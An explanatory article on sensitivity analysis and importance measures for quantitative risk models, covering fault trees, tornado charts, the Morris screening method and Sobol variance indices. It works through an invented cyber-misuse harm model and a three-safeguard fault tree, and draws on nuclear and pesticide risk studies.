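# Sensitivity and importance measures for finding what drives a risk estimate

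## Risk models and what it means for an input to drive the result

Sensitivity analysis studies how the output of a mathematical model depends on its inputs. Importance measures come from reliability engineering and rank the parts of a system by how much each affects whether the system fails. Analysts apply both to quantitative risk models, which combine many uncertain assumptions into one headline estimate, such as an expected annual loss or a probability of catastrophe. Anyone who wants to challenge or act on that estimate needs to know which assumptions drive it. "Drive" has several meanings, and the assumptions that drive an estimate in one sense can differ from those that drive it in another.

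### The parts of a quantitative risk model

A quantitative risk model consists of inputs, a rule for combining them, and an output. An input is any number or switch that the calculation needs, such as a probability, a rate, a damage figure, or a choice between two ways of building the model. The rule may be a formula or a logic diagram. One common formula multiplies how often a chain of events starts by the chance that it runs to the end and by the harm if it does. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, apply this formula to cyberattacks by people using AI, and split the frequency into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes in a year. A decision maker can then compare the output with a limit. The paper gives the example of US aviation regulators, who require that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing happen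 less than once per billion flight hours.

The analyst has to judge how finely to divide the chain. Narrow steps are easier to estimate individually, and they show where in the chain a countermeasure would have an effect. But, as Murray and colleagues point out, they also require the analyst to list particular pathways, and the list will miss some that an expert's overall estimate would have covered. The division also determines which inputs can be identified as drivers, because a method can rank only the inputs in the model.

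Few inputs are known exactly, so an analyst gives each one a probability distribution, which describes how likely its possible values are. When data are scarce, the analyst bases the distribution on expert judgment. In the procedure that Murray and colleagues follow, each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. The analyst then fits a distribution to the answers.

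Monte Carlo sampling carries this doubt through to the output. A computer draws a random value from each input's distribution, runs the model on those values and stores the result, then repeats the process thousands of times. The stored results form a distribution for the output. The Reactor Safety Study, the US government's large assessment of nuclear accident risk, already used this method in the 1970s, running a thousand trials for each safety system to get a median and 90% limits (Lambert, 1975, *Fault Trees for Decision Making in Systems Analysis*).

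### The misuse example

A small invented model shows the procedure. Its numbers describe no real attackers. People misuse some technology to cause financial damage, and

annual harm = actors × attempts per actor × success probability × damage per success.

Each input has a lognormal distribution, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. The distribution is defined by its median and the standard deviation of the logarithm (the log-standard deviation). The log-standard deviation determines the factor by which the true value might plausibly differ from the median. The four inputs are independent, so knowing one gives no information about the others.

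| Input | Median | Log-standard deviation | Middle 90% of the distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 1,000 | 1.0 | 190 to 5,200 |
| Attempts per actor per year | 10 | 0.5 | 4.4 to 23 |
| Success probability | 2% | 0.5 | 0.9% to 4.6% |
| Damage per success | $50,000 | 1.5 | $4,200 to $590,000 |

At the medians, 1,000 actors make 10,000 attempts, 200 of which succeed, and the harm is $10 million a year. One Monte Carlo draw might give 1,800 actors, 7 attempts each, a 2.5% success rate and $20,000 of damage per success, for a harm of $6.3 million. The next might give 600 actors, 12 attempts each, a 1.5% success rate and $400,000 of damage per success, for a harm of $43.2 million.

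This model can be solved by hand, so it is a useful check on the methods. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and the variances (squared standard deviations) of independent quantities add. The log-variance of annual harm is therefore 1.0² + 0.5² + 0.5² + 1.5² = 3.75, which gives a log-standard deviation of about 1.94. The median stays at $10 million, and the middle 90% of outcomes runs from about $0.4 million to $240 million, a factor of 24 either way. The mean, or expected annual loss, is about $65 million because a few very large outcomes raise it. Two analysts using the same model could therefore report headline estimates more than six times apart if one gave the median and the other the mean.

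### Fault trees, minimal cut sets and the safeguard example

Multiplication suits a chain in which every step must succeed. When a system has backups, engineers more often draw a fault tree, a logic diagram that starts from one unwanted outcome, called the top event, and works down through the failures that could cause it. The levels are connected by gates. An AND gate's output occurs only if every event beneath it occurs, while an OR gate's output occurs if at least one of them does.

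The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a heavy user of such trees, defines their terms in its *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2013). A basic event is an element that the analyst breaks down no further because no more detailed data are available. It is typically a piece of equipment out of action or a human error. A cut set is a combination of basic events that causes the top event, and it is minimal if all of those events are needed. In the glossary's example, a reactor loses its emergency cooling. Loss of outside power, failure of all the emergency diesel generators and failure of the electric cooling pumps together form a cut set. It is not minimal, because the pumps cannot run without electricity, so the two power failures are enough to stop the cooling.

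Minimal cut sets reduce a large fault tree to a list of the ways the system can fail. IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis* explains that a set with only one member is a single point of failure, with no redundancy. The *CSA Tutorial* (2026) from EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, teaches engineers to check the tree for mistakes by reading its cut sets, and then to compute importance measures from them.

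The second invented model, the safeguard example, is a fault tree with three basic events. A harmful request to an AI service succeeds if access control A fails, which happens with probability 0.001, or if filter B and monitor C both fail, with probabilities 0.05 and 0.1. The failures are independent. There are two minimal cut sets: A alone, and B with C. The second has probability 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, so the chance that a harmful request gets through is

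1 − (1 − 0.001) × (1 − 0.005) = 0.005995,

or about 6 in 1,000. Adding 0.001 and 0.005 gives 0.006, which is slightly too high because it counts twice the rare case in which both cut sets occur.

### Two lineages

Methods for ranking drivers developed in two fields, one of which was reliability engineering. According to Rausand (2005), Bell Telephone Laboratories first used fault trees in 1962 to study the launch control system of the Minuteman missile, and the Reactor Safety Study later extended the technique. In 1969 Z. W. Birnbaum proposed measuring a component's importance by the rate at which the system's reliability increases with the component's. In the 1970s William Vesely and Jerry Fussell proposed measuring it by the probability that the component is contributing to a failure, given that the system has failed. The nuclear industry took up probabilistic risk assessment after the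 Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and in 1981 the NRC published its *Fault Tree Handbook*, which was also used as a training course text. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) recounts that an early calculation gave such a low probability of mission success that the agency avoided this kind of analysis until the Challenger accident of 1986.

The other lineage began with people who ran large computer models in science and engineering and wanted to know which of many inputs deserved attention. In 1991, Max Morris published a way to screen long lists of inputs with relatively few model runs. Ilya Sobol' published a method for dividing a model's output variance among its inputs, in Russian in 1990 and in English in 1993. The two lineages overlap despite their different vocabularies. Lambert called an importance ranking "analogous to a sensitivity analysis", and Rausand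 notes that Birnbaum's measure is a partial derivative, the standard tool of classical sensitivity analysis.

### Four questions behind "what drives the risk"

*Functional ANOVA with Multiple Distributions* does not belong to either camp's founding literature, but it states a rule that both need.

The analyst should decide which question to answer before choosing a measure, because "what drives the risk" can mean at least four different questions. In the terms of *Functional ANOVA with Multiple Distributions* (2018), best practice is to frame the inference within a stated "setting".

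**Where would a small change move the output most?** In the misuse example, the inputs tie because the formula is a product, so a 1% rise in any input raises annual harm by 1%. In the safeguard example, the answer depends on whether the changes being compared are equal in absolute or proportional terms. Adding 0.0001 to A's failure probability raises the total by almost 0.0001, ten times the effect of adding it to B's. But cutting A's probability by a tenth lowers the total by about 1.7%, while cutting either B's or C's by a tenth lowers it by about 8.3%. Birnbaum's measure compares equal absolute changes, so it ranks A first.

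**Which safeguard's failure would raise the risk most?** If access control A is down, every harmful request succeeds. If filter B is down, monitor C still stops nine in ten, and the total rises only to about 0.10. A is therefore the most important safeguard to maintain. But improving A would help little because it already fails so rarely. A perfect A would lower the total from 0.006 to 0.005, while a perfect B would lower it to 0.001. *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (Vesely, Davis and colleagues, 1983) defined risk achievement worth for deciding what to maintain and risk reduction worth for deciding what to improve. Neither measure applies neatly to the misuse example, because its inputs are quantities and have no failed state.

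**Which input causes most of the uncertainty?** In the misuse example, a 1% change in any input matters equally, but the inputs differ in how much uncertainty they cause. If someone discovered the true damage per success, the 90% range for annual harm would shrink from a factor of 24 either way to a factor of 7.5. Discovering the true success probability would shrink it only to 22, so damage is the input to study. Analysts call choosing inputs this way factor prioritisation. *A model and sensitivity analysis of the quality economics of defect-detection techniques* (2016) describes its ideal use as setting priorities for research, on the assumption that every input costs the same to determine. Costs often differ, so a cheap study of the number of actors could be better value than an expensive one of damage.

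To decide which inputs to study further and which to fix, an analyst needs to know how much each input matters as well as how they rank. *A Comparison for Non-Specialists of Workflow Steps and Similarity of Factor Rankings* (2025) gives the case of three inputs with importance shares of 0.69, 0.29 and 0.02. The first is worth collecting more data on, and the analyst could set the third to any reasonable value. Shares of 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32 would produce the same ranking but justify neither step.

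**Which assumption would flip the decision?** The largest source of uncertainty may not be able to change the decision. Suppose a regulator would step in only if the misuse model's annual harm, with the other inputs at their medians, passed $500 million. Setting damage to the top of its 90% range brings the harm to only $118 million, so the regulator still wouldn't step in. An assumption that was never given a distribution, however, can change the decision. Suppose the operator in the safeguard example will accept at most 1 success per 100 harmful requests. The design passes at 0.006, and B's failure probability would have to rise from 0.05 to 0.09 to change that. But the calculation treats the failures of B and C as independent. If every request that gets past the filter also gets past the monitor, the total is 0.051, five times the limit. The NRC calls an assumption "key" when it could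 affect the results behind a decision and so may influence the decision itself.

The Reactor Safety Study faced the same problem with a system that sprays water inside the reactor building after an accident. Tests required workers to open a manual valve on each of the system's two lines, and leaving both open would disable it. The study put the chance of leaving one open at 1 in 100. If the two slips were independent, the chance of both would be 1 in 10,000; if the first guaranteed the second, it would be 1 in 100. Lambert reports that the study used an intermediate value of 1 in 1,000 and calculated a 2.4 in 1,000 chance that the system would be unavailable when needed. With all other figures unchanged, full independence would have given about 1.5 in 1,000 and full dependence about 11 in 1,000.

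## Varying one input at a time and screening many inputs

In one-at-a-time analysis, the analyst changes one input and keeps the others fixed, for example by recalculating the spray system's failure chance with a different assumption about the valves. This is the simplest kind of sensitivity analysis and still the most common. It suits small models whose inputs act separately. For larger models, the statistician Max Morris devised an extension that takes little computation and repeats the exercise from many random starting points. The results of both methods depend on choices the analyst makes before the first run.

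### Choices before the first run

An input can matter a great deal for one output and not at all for another. Suppose better data cut the log-standard deviation of damage per success in the misuse example from 1.5 to 1.0 and left its median at $50,000. The median annual harm would stay at $10 million, but the mean would fall from $65 million to $35 million, and the chance that annual harm exceeds $500 million would fall from 2.2% to 0.7%. The analyst could also study the logarithm of annual harm, which is easier to analyse. But a rise from $1 million to $10 million would then count the same as a rise from $100 million to $1 billion, and few decision makers would consider those equal.

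In published models, an input's influence also depends on the output being measured. Moksnes and Usher (2025), in *The relative importance of uncertain parameters and structural formulation*, modelled the cheapest way to bring electricity to everyone in Kenya and Benin. For Kenya's total cost, the discount rate was the second most influential of 14 inputs, scoring 0.50, behind electricity demand at 0.87. For the length of new distribution lines, the discount rate scored 0.07 and ranked below four other inputs.

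The ranges chosen for the inputs matter as much as the output. Analysts often vary every input by the same percentage. For example, *Model-based process design for surfactin production with Bacillus subtilis*, a study of a fermentation process, varied 17 parameters by 10% either way. This shows how strongly the model responds to each input but ignores how uncertain each input is. In the misuse example, varying each of the four inputs by 10% in turn would always move annual harm between $9 million and $11 million, even though damage per success is uncertain by a factor of 12 and the success probability by a factor of only 2.3. Ranking inputs by how much they contribute to the uncertainty requires a plausible range for each one, such as the range experts gave during elicitation.

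Analysts often mix the two conventions. The energy model in *Near-Term Emission Targets Need Immediate Attention in the USA* (2026) has about 350 uncertain inputs, and the analysis uses standard deviations from the base value wherever no published range exists. *Probabilistic pre-harvest intervals for cyproconazole in green coconut production in Brazil* varies a pesticide's half-life over a documented range of 3.5 to 16 days, and growth parameters by 20–35% around their calibrated values. When ranges are mixed this way, an input may rank low only because its default range is too narrow.

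When a model has hundreds of inputs, it can help to move some of them together. Campolongo, Cariboni and Saltelli (2007), in *An effective screening design for sensitivity analysis of large models*, adapted Morris's method so that all the inputs in a group shift at once, some up and some down, and the group gets a single score. This takes fewer model runs but doesn't identify which member of the group is responsible. In one of their tests, each of three groups mixed important and unimportant inputs. The groups scored 8.1, 7.1 and 6.4, which correctly showed that all three mattered about equally, although an exact calculation put the third slightly ahead of the second. Inputs that a single study would settle are natural candidates for a group.

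Choices of model structure can also be treated as inputs. Bolado-Lavin and Costescu Badea (2008), in *Review of Sensitivity Analysis Methods and Experience for Geological Disposal*, a European Commission report on nuclear waste, point out that the low and high settings of an input can stand for two competing submodels of the same process. Moksnes and Usher varied how finely their model divided the map and the year. The time resolution ranked third for Kenya's total cost, ahead of every fuel price and equipment cost. In the safeguard example, making the failures of B and C fully dependent raised the total to 0.051, whereas doubling B's failure probability would raise it only to 0.011. If an analyst leaves a structural choice out of the analysis, the ranking won't show how much it matters. A choice with three or more options needs care, because the options have no natural order and the size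 of a "step" between them is arbitrary.

### Derivatives, elasticities and tornado charts

The derivative of the output with respect to an input measures how fast the output changes as that input moves slightly from the base case. In the misuse example, with every input at its median, annual harm rises by $10,000 for each extra actor, $1 million for each extra attempt per actor, $5 million for each extra percentage point of success probability, and $200 for each extra dollar of damage per success. These figures have different units, so ranking them would be meaningless.

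Elasticity removes the units:

elasticity = derivative × input ÷ output.

Elasticity is the percentage change in the output for a 1% change in the input. All four inputs in the misuse example have an elasticity of 1, so elasticity can't rank them. In the safeguard example, it is 0.17 for A and 0.83 for both B and C.

A tornado chart brings in the ranges. The analyst runs the model with one input at a low value and then at a high value, keeps the others at their base values, and draws a bar between the two results. Stacking the bars with the longest on top gives the funnel shape behind the name. A model with k inputs needs 2k + 1 runs, or nine for the misuse example. With each input at its 5th and 95th percentiles, the bars are:

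| Input | Harm at 5th percentile | Harm at 95th percentile | Factor either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage per success | $0.85 million | $118 million | 11.8 |
| Actors | $1.9 million | $52 million | 5.2 |
| Attempts per actor | $4.4 million | $23 million | 2.3 |
| Success probability | $4.4 million | $23 million | 2.3 |

This ranking agrees with the log-standard deviations, as it should in a model this simple. The chart is easier to read on a logarithmic axis, because on an ordinary one the damage bar extends $108 million to the right of the base case and only $9 million to the left, which hides that the input is equally uncertain in both directions. If a bar crosses a decision limit, the natural next step is to find the break-even value of that input, where the estimate equals the limit.

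### What one-at-a-time runs miss

A tornado chart varies one input at a time, so it never tests two unusual values together. In the misuse example, setting damage to its 95th percentile adds $108 million to annual harm, and doing the same for actors adds $42 million. Adding both increases to the base case gives $160 million. But the model gives $611 million when both inputs are at their 95th percentiles, because each multiplies the effect of the other. That total exceeds the regulator's $500 million limit, which neither input comes near on its own. If the output is the logarithm of harm, the interaction disappears because the two effects add exactly.

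Saltelli and Annoni (2010), in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, used geometry to show how much of the input space varying one input at a time leaves out. Three inputs, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, define a cube with the base case at its centre. Moving one input to its limit reaches the middle of a face, never a corner. All the points tested therefore lie on or inside a ball that just touches the faces and fills about 52% of the cube. With ten inputs, the equivalent ball fills 0.25% of the space. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, note that even these percentages overstate the coverage, because the runs lie only along a cross inside the ball.

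The geometry measures how much of the input space the runs miss, not how wrong the resulting ranking is. If the effects of the inputs add up, the output at the corners can be predicted from runs that vary one input at a time, and Saltelli and colleagues exempt models that are proven to be linear. Most risk models fall outside that exemption because they multiply frequencies by probabilities or contain AND gates.

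The practice still persists. Andrea Saltelli, in UABDivulga's *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (2016), put the share of published analyses with this flaw at 96 in 100. Saltelli and colleagues offer several explanations. When only one input has moved, the cause of any change in the result is obvious. Modellers also trust their base case and don't like to move far from it. And a model is more likely to crash when many inputs change at once, although crashes can be useful because they expose errors in the code. The economist Edward Leamer gives a less flattering explanation, which is that an honest analysis may produce a range so wide that the client doesn't want to see it.

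### The Morris method

Morris's *Factorial Sampling Plans for Preliminary Computational Experiments* (1991) describes a method that still changes one input at a time but does not use a fixed base case. The method is meant to sort a long list of inputs into those to study further and those to hold constant.

The analyst first rescales each input's range to run from 0 to 1 and allows only a few evenly spaced levels, commonly four (0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1). The choice of scale matters when a range is wide. For an input between 10 and 10,000, even spacing in ordinary units gives levels of 10, 3,340, 6,670 and 10,000, with nothing between 10 and 3,340. Even spacing on a logarithmic scale gives 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000.

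The computer then picks a random starting point on this grid and runs the model. It moves one input, chosen at random, by a fixed step and runs the model again. That input stays at its new value while the next one moves, and so on until every input has moved once. The resulting path is called a trajectory. With four levels, the usual step is 2/3, which moves an input between 0 and 2/3 or between 1/3 and 1, so the runs use all four levels equally often.

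Each move gives one elementary effect:

elementary effect of xᵢ = [y(after the move) − y(before the move)] ÷ change in xᵢ.

Dividing by the change gives the same sign whether the input moved up or down. A trajectory through k inputs takes k + 1 runs and yields one elementary effect for each input. Repeating this from r random starting points takes r(k + 1) runs and gives r elementary effects for each input, with mean μ and standard deviation σ.

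Take the model y = 4x₁ + 10(x₂ − 0.5)². One possible trajectory is:

| Run | x₁ | x₂ | y | Elementary effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 3.83 | |
| 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1.61 | x₂: −2.22 ÷ 2/3 = −3.33 |
| 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 4.28 | x₁: 2.67 ÷ 2/3 = 4 |

Every trajectory gives 4 for x₁, so μ = 4 and σ = 0. For x₂, the result depends on the starting level. A move between 0 and 2/3 gives −3.33, and a move between 1/3 and 1 gives +3.33. These moves are equally likely, so μ approaches 0 over many trajectories. An analyst who ranked inputs by μ would therefore discard x₂.

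Campolongo and colleagues therefore proposed μ*, the mean of the absolute values of the elementary effects, which is 4 for x₁ and 3.33 for x₂. Calculating μ* needs no extra runs, and comparing it with μ recovers information about direction. If the two are equal in size, increasing the input always moves the output in the same direction. Morris's original remedy was to look at σ as well, which is 3.33 for x₂ and would have shown that the input matters. That works for one output but becomes laborious for a model with many outputs. A tornado chart of this model could also miss x₂. With x₁ at 0.5, the output is 4.5 at both ends of x₂'s range, so a bar drawn between the two results has no length.

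The method's main attraction is that it needs few model runs. For a model with 33 inputs, 10 trajectories take 10 × 34 = 340 runs. Trying every combination of a low and a high value for each input would take 2³³ runs, more than 8 billion. Campolongo and colleagues screened 56 inputs to a model of how a sulphur gas from ocean plankton reacts in the atmosphere. Each run took between one and five minutes, so their 570 runs would have taken about 10 to 48 hours if done one after another.

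### Reading the μ*–σ plot

Analysts usually plot each input as a point, with μ* on the horizontal axis and σ on the vertical. Inputs near the origin have little effect anywhere on the grid and are candidates for fixing at a constant value. Inputs far to the right but low down have a large, steady effect. Inputs high on the plot have an effect that varies across the grid, either because they act nonlinearly or because they interact with other inputs. The plot doesn't show which. In the worked example, x₂ has a large σ but doesn't interact with any other input.

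Bolado-Lavin and Costescu Badea repeat a test that Morris devised, using a formula with 20 inputs whose true effects are known. Four trajectories, or 84 runs, were enough to sort the inputs correctly into ten with negligible effects, three with linear effects, and seven with nonlinear effects or interactions.

The results depend on whether the output is annual harm or its logarithm. In the misuse example, the grid runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of each input, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. If the output is the natural logarithm of annual harm, μ* is 4.9 for damage, 3.3 for actors and 1.6 for each of the other two inputs, and every σ is zero. If the output is annual harm in dollars, μ* is about $280 million for damage, $240 million for actors and $150 million for each of the others. The order is the same, but the relative gaps are smaller, and σ is more than twice μ* for every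 input because each input's effect depends heavily on the values of the others.

These scores are not shares of a total, so they don't add up to 100%. They also depend on the inputs' units unless the analyst has rescaled the inputs. For this reason, *Near-Term Emission Targets Need Immediate Attention in the USA* uses a scaled elementary effect, which is multiplied by the standard deviation of the input and divided by that of the output. Moksnes and Usher's scores are also of this kind. Neither the scaled nor the unscaled version has a natural cut-off for "negligible", so the analyst has to choose and state one.

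### How many trajectories are enough

Both μ and μ* are averages of random samples, so their typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of trajectories, r. Halving the error takes four times as many runs. When every elementary effect of an input has the same sign, the error is roughly σ/√r.

For the logarithm of annual harm, σ is zero, so a single trajectory of five runs gives the exact ranking. When harm is measured in dollars, damage has a σ of about $580 million, and an estimate of its μ* from 10 trajectories has a typical error of about $180 million. The true μ* values of damage and actors differ by only about $40 million, so 10 trajectories could easily rank them in the wrong order, and an analyst would need hundreds to separate them reliably.

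The number of trajectories varies widely in published work. According to *Design of Experiments for Screening* (2015), Morris used three or four, and later work discusses 10 to 50. Campolongo and colleagues found that 210 runs on Morris's 20-input formula gave results broadly in line with those from 21,504. They also improved the coverage of small samples by generating 500 to 1,000 candidate trajectories and running the model only on the 10 or so that lay furthest apart.

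No fixed number of trajectories suits every model, but the analyst can add trajectories until the list of inputs to drop stops changing. That list often settles early because inputs with little effect anywhere have a small σ as well as a small μ*, which means the error in their scores is small. The order of the leading inputs takes longer to settle, but it matters less if a more detailed method will rank them afterwards.

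### When screening drops an input that matters

Screening can miss an important input. The best-known cause is that positive and negative effects cancel in the mean, which μ* prevents by averaging their absolute values. An input range that is too narrow can also cause this, and is harder to detect because the results don't show that the input could have varied more.

Screening can miss inputs that matter only under rare conditions, which is a particular concern in risk models. Suppose an input matters only when two others are both at their highest level, as with a backup that matters only after two other safeguards have failed. On a four-level grid, that happens at one point in 16, so 10 trajectories would miss the effect entirely about 52% of the time, and 50 trajectories about 4% of the time. A low score for such a component after 10 trajectories is therefore weak evidence that it is unimportant.

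The grid can also hide an effect. Suppose the worked example had a third input, which entered through the term 5cos(3πx₃). This term can change the output by 10, more than x₁ or x₂ can, but it has the same value at 0 as at 2/3, and the same value at 1/3 as at 1. Every elementary effect of x₃ is therefore zero, however many trajectories the analyst runs. Few risk models contain such regular waves, and repeating the screening with six levels would reveal this one.

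Failed runs can also distort screening results. *An Open Reliability Atlas of Sensitivity and Failure Modes* (2026) screens seven inputs to a simulator of human physiology, using the four-level grid with 20 trajectories. It computes an elementary effect only when the runs before and after the move both pass its checks. This keeps faulty output out of the averages, but an input that tends to make the simulator fail could lose some of its largest effects. Counting the discarded pairs for each input would show whether that has happened.

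One safeguard against dropping an important input is to run more samples for the inputs with low scores. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) describes a variant by Sohier and colleagues that adds samples only for those inputs. Another safeguard is to test the rejected inputs as a group. After screening 56 inputs, Campolongo and colleagues put the 14 lowest-ranked inputs in one group and the other 42 in a second, then compared the two with a variance-based method. The 14 rejected inputs accounted for less than 1% of the variance of each output.

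Lo Piano, Ferretti and colleagues (2017), in *Is it possible to improve existing sample-based algorithm*, prefer the total Sobol index to Morris's method even for screening, because they say it requires fewer modelling assumptions. Campolongo and colleagues found μ* an acceptable substitute for that index, which they say needs at least 100 runs per input. The runs saved by using μ* matter little for a model that runs in a fraction of a second, like the misuse example, but they matter much more when each run takes minutes.

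### A pesticide risk model

In *What parameters really matter?*, Scharlach, Skodras and Focks (2026) used the Morris method on a model of the danger pesticides pose to pond life. They combined a European regulatory model that predicts how much pesticide reaches the water with a model of how long exposed organisms survive. They measured risk as the factor by which exposure would have to be multiplied to kill half the organisms. Screening 20 inputs on a four-level grid with 100 trajectories took 2,100 runs.

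Water depth had the highest μ* for this measure. Catchment size (the area that drains into the pond) and the sorption coefficient (how strongly the pesticide binds to soil) had lower μ* but higher σ. Sediment properties and the pond's length and width barely mattered. Scharlach and colleagues kept depth, catchment size, sorption and the pesticide's half-life in water for closer study.

The team used judgment as well as the scores to choose that shortlist. Water solubility was also influential, but they left it out because they considered the half-life more relevant to how concentrations change over time. They also excluded the application date, which ranked among the top ten, because its effect depends on weather, which they had held fixed. A reader who saw only the final four inputs might wrongly conclude that the other 16 were all unimportant.

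Which inputs mattered also depended on the output. The half-life in water mattered for the risk measure but had a negligible effect on the peak concentration, which usually occurs soon after the pesticide is applied. Pond width showed the opposite pattern. An analyst who screened on peak concentration alone could have fixed the half-life at a single value even though it affects survival.

A follow-up variance-based analysis of the four remaining inputs ranked them differently from the screening. For pesticides that bind moderately or strongly to soil, catchment size overtook water depth as the main driver of the risk measure. The two analyses are not strictly comparable, because the second varied sorption over much narrower ranges. Both also varied catchment size widely, from 0.1 to 10 hectares, whereas the standard regulatory scenario fixes it at 0.45. Scharlach and colleagues acknowledge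 that this wide range may explain why the risk measure was so sensitive to catchment size.

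## Dividing the output's variance among the inputs with Sobol indices

The follow-up analysis that moved catchment size above water depth in the pesticide model was variance-based. Variance-based methods calculate what percentage of the output's variance comes from each input. Analysts call these percentages Sobol indices, after Ilya Sobol'. They are easier to interpret than Morris scores, which have no natural cut-off, but they usually take many more model runs. They also depend on the scale on which the analyst measures the output. In the misuse example, damage per success accounts for 20%, 60% or 92% of the variance, depending on the index and the scale.

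### Splitting the variance

The method assumes that the inputs are independent. (Correlated inputs need other tools, such as Shapley effects.) It breaks the output Y into a sum of terms, each built from averages:

1. The first term is the mean of the output, f₀ = E[Y].
2. For each input, the analyst holds that input at one value, averages the output over all the others and subtracts the mean. This gives the input's main effect, fᵢ = E[Y | Xᵢ] − f₀.
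3. For each pair of inputs, the analyst holds both, averages over the rest, and subtracts the mean and the two main effects. What remains is the interaction of the pair.
4. The same step follows for groups of three, four and so on. The last term contains whatever is still unexplained, so the terms add up to Y exactly.

Each term after the first averages to zero over any one of its own inputs. When the inputs are independent, this makes the terms uncorrelated with each other, so their variances add:

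Var(Y) = sum of Vᵢ (single inputs) + sum of Vᵢⱼ (pairs) + … + V₁₂…ₖ (all k inputs together).

A model with k inputs has 2ᵏ − 1 such pieces, or 15 for the misuse example.

Take the model y = x₁x₂, where x₁ is equally likely to be 1 or 3 and x₂ is equally likely to be 1 or 5. The mean of y is 6, and the four possible outcomes split as follows:

| x₁ | x₂ | y | Main effect of x₁ | Main effect of x₂ | Interaction |
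|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −3 | −4 | +2 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | +3 | −4 | −2 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | −3 | +4 | −2 |
| 3 | 5 | 15 | +3 | +4 | +2 |

In every row, 6 plus the three effects equals y. The variances of the last three columns are 9, 16 and 4, which add up to 29, the variance of y. So x₁ alone accounts for 31% of the variance, x₂ alone for 55%, and their interaction for 14%.

### What to research and what to fix

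The first-order index of an input is its main effect's share of the variance:

S = Var(E[Y | X]) ÷ Var(Y).

The total index adds every interaction that involves the input. It equals the share of variance that would remain, on average, if all the other inputs were known:

T = E[Var(Y | all inputs except X)] ÷ Var(Y).

In the small example, S is 31% for x₁ and 55% for x₂, while T is 45% and 69%. The total indices add up to more than 100% because both include the interaction between x₁ and x₂.

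The first-order index is the one to use when deciding which input to research first. *Monte Carlo estimators of first- and total-orders Sobol' indices* (Azzini, Mara and Rosati, 2020) explains that it is the expected reduction in the output's variance from learning the input's true value. This reduction is an average over the possible findings, and a particular finding can increase the variance. In the misuse example, annual harm has a standard deviation of about $420 million. That would fall to $40 million if research showed that damage per success was exactly $50,000, but rise to $466 million if research showed it was $590,000, the top of the 90% range.

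The total index is the one to use when deciding which inputs to fix at a constant value. If T is zero, the input has no effect on the variance, alone or in combination. A first-order index of zero doesn't guarantee this. The Ishigami function, a standard test case, is

y = sin x₁ + 7 sin² x₂ + 0.1 x₃⁴ sin x₁,

with each input spread evenly between −π and π. The third input appears only as a multiplier of sin x₁, which averages zero, so its first-order index is zero. Its total index is 24%, and an analyst who fixed it would lose about a quarter of the variance.

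### The misuse example worked exactly

The misuse model is simple enough for exact formulas. Write vᵢ for the log-variance of input i and V for the sum of all four, 3.75. For any lognormal quantity, the mean of the square divided by the square of the mean is eᵛ. Its variance is therefore its squared mean times (eᵛ − 1). Annual harm is a product of independent lognormals, so it is lognormal too, and

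Var(Y) = E[Y]² × (eⱽ − 1).

For the first-order index, hold input i at a known value and average over the others. The result is Xᵢ times the means of the other inputs, and its variance is E[Y]² × (e^vᵢ − 1). Dividing by Var(Y) gives

Sᵢ = (e^vᵢ − 1) ÷ (eⱽ − 1).

For the total index, hold everything except input i. The output is then Xᵢ times a known number, so its variance is Var(Xᵢ) times the square of that number. Averaging over the other inputs replaces the square with the product of their mean squares, which gives E[Y]² × (e^vᵢ − 1) × e^(V − vᵢ). Dividing by Var(Y) and simplifying,

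Tᵢ = (1 − e^−vᵢ) ÷ (1 − e^−V).

Cousin, Janon and colleagues (2014), in *On the consistency of Sobol indices with respect to stochastic ordering*, derive the same building blocks for any product of independent inputs, lognormal or not.

On the logarithmic scale the model is a sum, so there are no interactions. Both indices equal vᵢ ÷ V.

| Input | Log-variance | First-order, dollars | Total, dollars | Either index, logarithm |
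|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage per success | 2.25 | 20.4% | 91.6% | 60.0% |
| Actors | 1.00 | 4.1% | 64.7% | 26.7% |
| Attempts per actor | 0.25 | 0.7% | 22.7% | 6.7% |
| Success probability | 0.25 | 0.7% | 22.7% | 6.7% |
| Sum | 3.75 | 25.9% | 201.7% | 100% |

When the output is measured in dollars, the four inputs acting alone explain about 26% of the variance, and interactions between them explain the other 74%. The interaction between damage and actors accounts for 35% of the variance, the other five pairs for 14%, and combinations of three or four inputs for 25%. Most of the variance comes from cases in which several inputs are high at once, and a tornado chart doesn't include those cases.

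The success probability shows why the two indices should be read separately. Its first-order index is 0.7%, so research on it alone would barely reduce the variance in dollars. But fixing it at its mean of about 2.3% would remove 23% of the variance, and the analysis would understate how large the harm could be.

### Choosing the output scale

The dollar and logarithmic columns describe the same model with the same uncertainties, but they differ because variance measures squared distance from the mean, and the scale determines which distances are large. In dollars, a deviation of $1 billion counts a million times as much as a deviation of $1 million, so a few extreme years dominate the variance. The dollar scale suits decisions about absolute sums, such as how much an insurer should hold in reserve. On a logarithmic scale, every doubling counts the same, which suits an analyst who wants to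 know whether the estimate is right to within a factor of ten.

The 74% interaction in the dollar column arises only because the model multiplies the inputs. It doesn't mean that the actors influence the damage or that the inputs are otherwise related.

In the misuse example, both scales rank the inputs the same way. That holds for any product of independent lognormals, because every formula above rises with the input's log-variance. In other models, the ranking can change with the scale. Becker (2014), in *Improvement of the Reliability and Robustness of Variance-Based Sensitivity Analysis*, examined a computer model of a hypothetical store for low- and intermediate-level nuclear waste in an old salt mine. The leading input for most of the simulated period was the rate at which the salt closes in around the waste when the radiation dose was measured in ordinary units. After Becker compressed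 the high doses, the leading input was the initial permeability of a seal. That permeability largely determines when the seal fails, and failure typically changes the dose by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

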